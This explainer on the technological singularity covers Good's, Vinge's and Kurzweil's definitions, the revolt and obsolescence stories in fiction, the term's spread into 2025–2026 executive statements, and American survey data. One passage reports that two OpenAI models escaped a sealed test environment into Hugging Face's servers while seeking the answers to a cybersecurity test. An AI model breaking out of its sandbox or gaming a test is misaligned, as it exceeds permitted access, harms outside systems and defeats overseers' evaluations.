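# Public awareness of the technological singularity, and how fiction and media shape expectations of advanced AI

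## What is the technological singularity, and which two stories are told about it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence advances so fast that people can no longer predict or control human affairs. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in specialist essays from the 1950s onward, and it has since entered everyday speech. Far more people know advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from stories than from those essays, and two storylines recur. In one, robots revolt. In the other, machines make people unnecessary without violence, by doing all valued work better or more cheaply.

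The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero. In physics, it is the infinitely dense centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil says he uses the word as a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence. Other writers have used the metaphor for quite different claims.

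### Three meanings of the word

The intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each generation arriving faster than the last. The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described it as a series of engineering steps. The main problem, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed that could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and a little more money would then buy a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, meaning progress far faster than any science had ever seen. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

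Three years later, Good (1965) condensed this into a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It is hard to dispute that such a machine would be better than people at designing machines, but later improvements would not necessarily come faster, because each may also be harder to find than the last. Good had allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

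Two later terms name the stages of this process. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, which is roughly Good's ultraintelligent machine. AGI matters to Good's argument because AI research is an intellectual task, so an AGI could by definition help to make its successor. Neither term has a precise test. Some expert surveys instead use a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person as their threshold, which is easier to check.

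In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a limit on prediction, a point where "our models must be discarded". He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. These minds could be computers, but he also thought that networks might "wake up", that people might merge with their machines, or that biologists might improve the human brain. He thought superintelligence would take more than speed, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. He noticed this limit on prediction partly through writing fiction, because writers who extrapolated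 carefully from known science kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

Kurzweil uses the term in a more measurable sense. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each advance in technology makes the next one easier, so progress compounds. He estimated that the pace of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore see roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He puts the singularity at around 2045 and expects people to merge with their technology.

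These claims are compatible in their mild forms, but the strong versions tend to contradict one another, as Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Anyone who extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099 is forecasting a world that cannot be forecast, according to Vinge's argument. They are also ignoring Good's explosion, which would bend the curve upward as soon as machines took over the research. Yudkowsky illustrated Vinge's position with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since you must play as well as it does to know where it will move. The example also shows a limit of the argument, because a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still safely predict who will win. Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning, which people pick up from a blog post about a newspaper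 article, that some crazy nerds expect something huge and unspecified to happen. That meaning may be the most important for a study of public awareness, since a person can hold it without having met any of the arguments.

The term is also ambiguous about who becomes superintelligent. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) found that every careful account includes acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence, but that these accounts describe two very different scenarios. In one, machines surpass people, often with disastrous results. In the other, people enhance themselves and escape disease and ageing. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on the use of one word for both.

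### A feedback loop in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how Good's loop differs from Kurzweil's curve. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before. Under steady exponential growth, every generation takes two years to build. Under feedback, the first also takes two years, but each generation speeds up work on the next, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on.

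| Generation | Capability (start = 1) | Years elapsed, steady growth | Years elapsed, feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 3.999996 |

On the steady schedule, capability after *t* years is 2^(*t*/2), which becomes enormous but is finite on every date. On the feedback schedule, the waiting times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. The tenth arrives about a day and a half before the four years are up. Capability when each generation appears is 4/(4 − *t*). This formula divides by zero at *t* = 4, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

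The time per generation need not halve for the total to be finite. If the first generation takes *T* years and each later one takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time before it, the total is *T*/(1 − *r*) whenever *r* is below 1. With *T* = 2 and *r* = 0.9, the total is twenty years. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential and has no end date; if *r* is above 1, progress slows down. When Vinge wrote of new minds arriving "on a still-shorter time scale", he asserted only that each step is shorter than the last, which does not guarantee a finite total. For example, waiting times of 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on (two years divided by the number of the generation) keep shrinking, yet their total grows without limit.

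Kurzweil's forecast is one of the finite cases, as he has said in both books, but his numbers can mislead. He wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the pace of 2000, in fourteen years and then the same again in seven. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, objects that this reasoning, taken literally, soon becomes absurd. The intervals would run out in 2028 if they kept halving, but they don't halve when the pace doubles every decade. They are then about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total grows without limit as more are added. Bess's practical objection, that nothing keeps growing exponentially for ever, still holds.

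It applies even more strongly to the feedback schedule. No laboratory will produce infinitely many generations of AI systems, so a serious version of the claim is that the loop runs fast for a while and stops far above human ability. Its speed depends on what the loop has to include. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, divides the loop into software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delay, which is the time needed to train a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires building factories. An explosion could run at the speed of training if better software were enough, but construction times would slow it down if it also needed more chips.

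### Revolt and obsolescence

In the robot revolt, machines turn on people and fight them for power. They typically begin as servants or weapons, develop wills of their own and come to see their makers as the enemy. *Enslaved Minds*, a scholarly essay on AI and slavery, finds a motive for revolt in the history of labour, in which people gained a life of ease by handing the work to an exploited underclass. A machine that supplies only muscle raises no moral difficulty, but the essay suggests that a thinking machine might be as justified in breaking free as human slaves were. In other versions, the machines are simply malicious. Eden reports that nearly all serious writers on the singularity reject malice as a projection of human traits onto machines. The danger they describe is a capable system that pursues some other goal and is indifferent to what happens to people along the way.

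In the story of economic obsolescence, employers buy cheaper systems and customers prefer better services until most people have no work that anyone will pay for. This requires no motive on the machines' part. Good already expected efficient low-grade robots, designed by the main machines, to cause unemployment. Vinge thought that an ever smaller elite would do the truly productive work, and that long-standing predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Even people with a generous income might lack purpose or any influence over what happens next. The most extreme version of the story can be as grim as a war. Vinge recalled the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

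Both fears are about as old as the electronic computer. According to a 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog, newspapers in the time of the British computing pioneer Alan Turing warned that people might die out as "victims of their own brain products". They also warned that thinking machines would make many essential workers redundant and reduce the rest to "moronic button-pushers".

Neither story depends on a singularity, and each fits some meanings of the word better than others. An intelligence explosion fits the story of a machine revolt, because it can produce a rival to humanity almost overnight. Kurzweil's steady curve of progress leaves time for machines to displace workers slowly, although he expects people to keep up by merging with AI. Vinge's singularity is a point beyond which people cannot predict the future. It fits neither story well, because an author who describes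 the goals and actions of superintelligent machines in detail assumes that people can predict them.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at the University of Cambridge, place these two fears in a wider scheme of four hopes, each paired with a fear. They based the scheme on an analysis of Anglophone Western portrayals of AI in fiction and non-fiction. *Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, explains the pairs as follows.

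| Hope | Parallel fear |
| --- | --- |
| Immortality: AI helps people to live much longer and healthier lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease: machines take over the work nobody wants to do | Obsolescence: machines put people out of work |
| Gratification: people spend their free time on whatever gives them pleasure, with AI's help | Alienation: people come to prefer machines to one another |
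| Dominance: AI supplies powerful new means of defence | Uprising: the power people built turns on them |

Cave and Dihal argue that each hope is unstable, because whatever would fulfil it also makes the matching fear possible. A machine that can do all of a person's work frees that person from drudgery but also removes the reason to pay them. Which outcome follows depends largely on control. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which drew on four expert workshops, reports that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI, based on an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles.

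Obsolescence and uprising are in different rows, so they come from different wishes. Obsolescence comes from the wish to be free of work, and uprising from the wish for power over others. Either could happen without the other. The Royal Society also lists AI that makes humans obsolete separately from AI that enslaves or destroys them. The distinction is less clear in actual plots. If thinking machines rebel because people made them do all the work, as in the slavery version of the revolt, the uprising comes from the wish to be free of work.

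The labels also change meaning when researchers turn them into survey questions, as Cave and colleagues did in Britain. Their statement for uprising, that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", does not mention violence and would also cover a peaceful loss of influence. Their statement for obsolescence included replacing people in relationships and socialising as well as in jobs, which overlaps with alienation. They attribute this overlap to an oversight. A respondent who recognises either statement has not necessarily recognised the storyline it was meant to represent. The scheme is also specific to the English-speaking West. Cave and colleagues warn against extending their findings to the rest of the world, and note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend.

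## How did the singularity pass from specialist essays into everyday speech?

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is one sentence in an obituary of the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of about 25 years, wrote it for fellow mathematicians. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and Ulam does not say which of the two men chose the word. His readers would have known its technical meaning, which suits the idea well. However close you look to an essential singularity, the function comes as near as you like to every possible value.

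Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine had a different specialist audience. He first presented the material in talks at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to electrical engineers in January 1963, according to his own note, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Most of the abstract describes a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. Little more than a sentence covers the intelligence explosion. In it, Good notes that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines and asks "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge later made a similar limit on prediction central to his argument. A few years after the paper, Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so he probably reached more people through the film's computer than through the paper.

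Vinge introduced a general audience to the word "singularity" as a name for what would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. In January 1983 he wrote a column for *Omni*, a glossy monthly that mixed science with science fiction and sold hundreds of thousands of copies. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will reach a transition like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Ulam had taken his metaphor from mathematics, but a black hole is much easier to picture, and technology executives would use a related term, "event horizon", forty years later.

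Vinge used the idea in his novels, but his 1993 essay did more to spread it. He wrote it for a symposium that March, sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, so his first audience was largely aerospace people. A magazine and a permissive copyright notice helped it reach more readers. *Whole Earth Review*, which had roots in the Californian counterculture, printed a slightly changed version that winter, according to the copy of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) that Carnegie Mellon University's robotics institute put online. On the copy at his own university, Vinge allowed anyone to copy, translate and distribute the whole essay in any medium, as long as they kept the notice. The first popular web browser came out the same year, and programmers and science-fiction readers passed the essay around for the rest of the decade.

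### Joy, Kurzweil and the popular press

Bill Joy's article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* appeared in the technology magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, and had written software that much of the industry relied on, so he was harder to dismiss than a novelist might have been. He traced his unease to 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and was given part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book.

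One passage in Kurzweil's book troubled Joy especially, and he quoted it at length. It describes two ways in which people might lose out to intelligent machines. In the first, people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complex that switching them off would be suicide. In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. Readers of the book learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford any. Joy's essay, the most widely discussed warning of its time, was therefore mainly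 about people becoming economically obsolete, as its title suggests, rather than about robots attacking them.

Joy most feared self-replication, because an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or a robot might make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil answered in his 2005 book that a broad ban would drive the work underground and deprive the world of its benefits, and he accepted only narrow limits.

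That book, *The Singularity Is Near*, became a *New York Times* bestseller and did more than any other work to make the term familiar. Kurzweil was already well known for inventing a reading machine for blind people. He also gave dates, which made his claims easy to report. He predicted that the singularity would come in 2045 and that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him. His record as a forecaster is part of his appeal, but people disagree about how good it is. In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent, and some independent estimates are much lower. Predictions like his often need interpretation before anyone can score them, so a forecaster scoring his own has a lot of discretion.

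Institutions then took up the term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. The meetings brought programmers, philosophers and wealthy donors together with reporters, and some speakers were sceptics. In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited private institute in California that offered a ten-week graduate programme and shorter courses for executives. It aimed to teach leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to humanity's great challenges, and students didn't need to believe in superintelligence to attend. For many businesspeople, "singularity" became a brand name for fast technological change.

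In February 2011, *Time*, which then distributed about 3.3 million copies a week, put the singularity on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". In the article, Lev Grossman told readers to treat the idea as a serious hypothesis, and he covered superintelligent machines as well as longer lives. But anyone who saw only the cover at a news-stand saw the singularity presented as a promise about ageing. Eden says people confuse two scenarios under the word "singularity", and the cover advertised the one in which people enhance themselves.

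Documentaries of those years had a similar slant. *Transcendent Man* (2009) is a portrait of Kurzweil that dwells on his hope of bringing back his dead father in some form, while Doug Wolens's *The Singularity* (2012) gave critics more room. Google hired Kurzweil at the end of 2012, and in 2014 Hollywood released *Transcendence*, a thriller about the singularity. When Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, appeared in 2024, ChatGPT had been public for a year and a half. He kept his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. The 2029 forecast had sounded extravagant in 2005, but by 2024 some heads of AI laboratories expected human-level AI by then or sooner.

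### The executives take up the word

In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He was more definite that June in a blog essay, *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In discussions of AI, "takeoff" means the period in which AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

His argument rests on several feedback loops. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times more productive, and AI researchers could use the same tools to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", conceding that it was not a system rewriting its own code without help. Money is another loop, since the value that AI creates pays for more data centres. Robots might eventually create a third by building the factories that make more robots and chips. Even so, he wrote,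 people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with people amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon asking when it can write a novel.

Altman supported this by writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. This is true of exponential growth, but it is a reason not to use the word "singularity", because steady exponential growth never reaches one and has no horizon to be past. He came closest to a definite threshold when he wrote that progress would be quite different if AI allowed a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, but he did not claim that this had happened.

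Altman's essay drew attention well beyond the readers of his blog. Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media and suggested that new research might support him. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thanked Altman for the essay but objected that it was meant to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Futurism's *Gary's Jawed* reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, complained of "bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep".

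In 2026 the statements became more frequent and more direct. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, announced at the start of the year that the singularity had arrived, and repeated the claim through the summer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind closed Google's developer conference in May by telling the audience that they were standing in the foothills of the singularity. Altman returned to the subject on a podcast published on 25 July, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had been waiting for this his whole life.

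The remark had extra force because, days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers. Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances, including the break-in, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. So people were using "singularity" to describe both the gentle transition that Altman expected to be "hugely positive" and an incident that sounded to many people like the start of a robot revolt.

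Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred "the AI exponential" to "the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. His term is arguably the more accurate name for what Altman had described. But his co-founder Jack Clark quoted Vinge and told economists and officials that "The singularity is here" in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark published the text as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*.

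Clark made the most substantial case of any of these speakers. He said that AI systems were now better and more efficient at writing software than the vast majority of software engineers, and that researchers at Anthropic were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He also said that AI had contributed core insights to the solution of long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize, and that biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch. He described all this as "convincing evidence". It is good evidence that AI is speeding up science, but weaker evidence for a singularity in Vinge's sense, beyond which nobody can forecast. In the same speech, Clark cited a model's forecast that AI could raise the output of the American economy by nearly half by 2030 if the technology keeps improving.

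That forecast comes from a Chinese news report, 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), which shows how widely the word had spread and how its meaning had changed. Clark's text defines the singularity as progress so quick that people find it hard to keep up. The Chinese agency explained it as AI developing beyond human control, but also reported Clark's view that AI was still under human control, so by the agency's definition the singularity Clark had announced had not yet happened.

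### Stripe sets a date

The payments company Stripe went furthest in treating the singularity as an ordinary business fact. In its August letter to investors, Stripe (2026) called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked", but said it had decided that the singularity began on 1 January and had operated on that basis since. It set aside "millenarian forecasts" and reported only a large inflection in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start firms.

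Statisticians can at least count new firms, but the number could rise for many reasons, including the one Altman gave in 2025, that AI lets far more people create software. A boom in small companies does not require a machine that surpasses its makers. Stripe had in effect kept the word "singularity" but changed its meaning. The word was also useful to the company. Axios obtained the letter, and its *Scoop* (2026) reported that Stripe considered private ownership the best structure for such a consequential moment, which suggested that it would not go public soon.

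Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* pointed out that the people declaring the singularity either had money riding on it or were in the business of moving that money around. This is a fair reason to discount the announcements. OpenAI needed enormous sums for computing, and Anthropic was a month from selling shares to the public when Clark spoke. Clark acknowledged the problem himself, describing his role as both a narrator of what was happening in AI and one of the people making it happen. Self-interest does not settle the question, though. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips the AI companies buy, and few people had gained more from excitement about AI. He nevertheless dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

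### What would settle it?

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) restated his definition of the singularity as the event of creating, or becoming, creatures who surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He wrote that what follows is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". This threshold is demanding, but an observer could at least tell when it had clearly not been met, because an AI that still loses to people at some intellectual task has not reached it.

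The statements of 2025 and 2026 instead describe a process already under way. Altman said in July that the transition was part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*, in Tom's Hardware, noted that neither he nor Hassabis had named a threshold for deciding whether the singularity has begun. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that if the change begins while people remain in charge and daily life looks normal, each new thing that AI learns to do can count as another sign that it has begun.

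The philosopher Nick Bostrom partly defended Altman, as The Week also reported. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon without noticing, although they can never return. On this view, the ordinariness of life in 2026 is not evidence against Altman, though it does not support him either. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, but nobody has proposed an equivalent calculation for AI. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day, because the systems do not keep learning from experience.

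The executives had not supplied a test, so their critics applied their own. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that none of them had defined the term and went through the existing definitions. Kurzweil's singularity had not arrived because people had not merged with computers. Another definition requires that people lose the ability to look ahead, and he thought they had not. For Good's version, he used ten tasks from a bet about AI matching the best people and estimated that current systems could do two at most. Counts like this go out of date quickly. He made his around the end of July, and by October Clark was telling the IMF about Navier–Stokes. Marcus thought Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer claim.

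His argument about control is less convincing. He wrote that people can still switch AI off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. He also wrote that a person at OpenAI had started the test involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and that ordinary safeguards would have stopped the break-in. That may all be true, but the passage that alarmed Joy in 2000 described people who could reach the switch and could no longer risk using it. An off switch is not very reassuring if competition for money is enough to stop everyone from using it.

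Two business-school academics, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, gave the fullest scholarly reply in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Marcus thought nobody knew what the word meant, but they considered its meaning precise. By their definition, machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself, and they said current systems do neither. A model's internal numbers, called weights, stop changing when training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from what it did.

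This is a sound point about individual models, but Good's loop only needs machines that design better successors, and each generation could have frozen weights while running. Riemer and Peter's stronger point is that people still start and direct every round of training. Axios agreed that people choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, but noted that AI was taking over parts of the work. Laboratories could measure and publish how much of this work people still do, so this objection comes close to a usable test.

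Their other objection is that intelligence has no single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. Vinge's phrase "every intellectual and creative dimension" avoids this problem, because a machine that was better at everything would be ahead however anyone weighted the different abilities. The objection is stronger against the loose claims of 2026, which are based on striking successes in some areas and leave out failures in others.

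Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, used different criteria. He said the singularity would involve AI escaping control, setting its own goals and being able to sustain itself. In the Hugging Face case, the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test would be reasonable for a robot revolt, but it is a poor one for an intelligence explosion, because obedient machines could carry that out on instructions.

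Tom's Hardware proposed that in an intelligence explosion, the capability obtained from each unit of computing should climb steeply. This is a good economic measure, but the article's evidence does not fit it. It cited a fourfold rise in OpenAI's bill for running its models during 2025 and a fall in its profit margin. A company's bill can rise because it has more customers or they ask for longer answers, so neither figure gives the cost of a fixed level of ability. The article also mentioned a cheaper Chinese model that had matched OpenAI's best at finding known security flaws, which suggests that the cost of at least one ability was falling.

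### The rapture of the geeks

The oldest complaint about the singularity is that it is a religion in disguise. Some evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when Christ will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In the 1990s the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", and Richard Dooling titled his 2008 book about it *Rapture for the Geeks*. That year the science journalist John Horgan wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that popular books on robotics and AI share the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers feel trapped in a flawed world and expect to live in purified bodies in a new one.

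The idea of the singularity does resemble religion, and some of the resemblance comes from its own advocates. Kurzweil hopes for an end to death and for the return of his father. Good predicted in 1965 that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Stripe was careful to distance itself from millenarian forecasts, but it still drew the comparison. The newsletter ftav remarked in *the silicon god delusion* that people would once have called a priest and a doctor for a chief executive who talked about the singularity.

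Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book that he had begun studying technology trends to time his inventions for the market, not to find an alternative to traditional faith. This explains his motives, but they don't show whether the critics or the defenders are right. Good's argument rests on premises that could be false, and showing that its conclusion resembles the Book of Revelation does not test them.

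The comparison also fits some versions of the singularity much better than others. Believers in the Rapture consider it certain, and good news for themselves. Joy thought the technology might kill everyone, including its builders, and wanted them to stop. Vinge devoted his 2007 talk to the possibility that the singularity would never happen, and to what people should plan for in that case.

Vinge and Kurzweil also made forecasts that could be proven wrong. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil has committed himself to 2029 and 2045. The newer claim that the singularity began last January, and has left daily life much as it was, is far harder to disprove. On this point, the charge of faith applies better to the executives of 2026 than to the enthusiasts MacLeod was joking about.

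## How many people know of the singularity, and what do they expect from advanced AI?

About two in five American adults said in April 2023 that they were aware of the concept of an "AI singularity", according to Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, a survey of 2,203 people. People who don't know the term can still expect machines to become more intelligent than humans, and they can expect this without fearing it, as Kurzweil does. Pollsters have measured familiarity with the term, expectation of such machines, and fear of them, and the results differ so much that no single figure can represent public awareness of the singularity.

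### The word and the idea

Morning Consult, a polling company, loosely defined the singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. This definition describes the arrival of superintelligence but leaves out the feedback loop in Good's argument and the limit on prediction in Vinge's. The company also asked people whether they knew the term without testing whether they could explain it. Other answers in the survey are a reason for caution, because seven in ten adults believed that existing AI tools could achieve AGI, but only three in five had seen, heard or read anything about AGI. At least a tenth of the sample therefore gave an opinion about something they had first encountered in the questionnaire.

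The survey is also old. When it was conducted, ChatGPT had been public for about four months, two-thirds of adults had never used an AI tool, and Altman's announcements were two years away. The share of people who know the term is probably higher now, but it is hard to say how much higher because the large 2025 and 2026 polls discussed below cover AI in general, superhuman intelligence or extinction, not the term.

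More people hold the idea, at least in its loose form. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 American citizens whether any technology would become more intelligent than people. Nineteen percent said it had already happened, 46 percent said it was likely to happen eventually, and 23 percent thought it unlikely. By a definition close to Morning Consult's, about a fifth of Americans believed that the singularity had already happened.

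Those answers depend on what people mean by intelligence. In another survey, YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking with that of various people. Those who thought AI better than humans in general outnumbered those who thought it worse by 4 percentage points. The gap was 45 points when the comparison was with the average toddler, 27 with the average high-school student and 1 with the average college professor. These differences fit Riemer and Peter's objection that intelligence has no single scale. Neither survey covered self-improving machines or a future beyond prediction, so they don't show how many people would accept the singularity as Good or Vinge described it.

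### Chatbots come to mind before robots

For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Twenty-nine percent named chatbots. Only 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Seven percent named images and videos, 6 percent named generative AI or language models, and 4 percent gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology.

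Eight percent is a small share, given that most people have seen these stories. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. But Pew recorded only each person's first association, and people who think of ChatGPT first may well also think of the Terminator.

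Robots were more prominent in people's descriptions of AI before chatbots became well known. In the British survey "Scary Robots", Cave and colleagues asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. A quarter mentioned robots, while 42 percent gave a plausible definition involving computers that think, learn or make decisions. Fourteen people brought up fiction, and every specific work they named was a film or a television series. Nearly 8 percent expressed anxiety instead of explaining AI, often in a single word such as "creepy". The British and American questions are too different for an exact comparison, but it would be natural for people to draw on stories when they had no AI product to describe.

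The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center, and 96 percent had heard at least a little.

### Who names AI as a threat without help?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future), has run the most useful series of surveys on unprompted concern. Each survey asks roughly 300 American adults to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" alone does not count. The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares, assuming 300 people in each survey.

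| Survey | Named AI | Rise since the previous survey | Largest rise that chance would plausibly produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 points | 6.3 points |
| August 2026 | 34% | 10 points | 7.2 points |

With so few people, the result depends a good deal on who happens to answer. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give a particular answer, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the August survey, *p* is 0.34 and *n* is 300, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.0273, or 5.4 percentage points. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 29 to 39 percent.

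The same arithmetic gives a range of roughly 19 to 29 percent for December 2025. The two ranges just touch, but the change could still be real, because chance would have to push the two surveys in opposite directions to produce the whole gap. The margin of error for the difference combines both uncertainties and is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or 7.2 points. The 10-point rise is larger than chance would plausibly produce. If opinion had not moved, a gap that large would turn up in less than one in a hundred pairs of surveys. The rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be noise, and the one before it is borderline.

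The samples may also be biased, because the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and Prolific's users may follow AI news more closely than other Americans. Some participants also gave careless or contradictory answers. Otto, who reported the December result, thought the 24 percent was not very meaningful by itself, and the Observatory gave the same warning about the 34 percent. The trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because a bias that stays the same from one survey to the next cancels out when they are compared.

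The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years. Awareness rose 9 points in twenty months and then 10 points in eight, but the margins of error on both rises are wide enough that the pace may not have changed.

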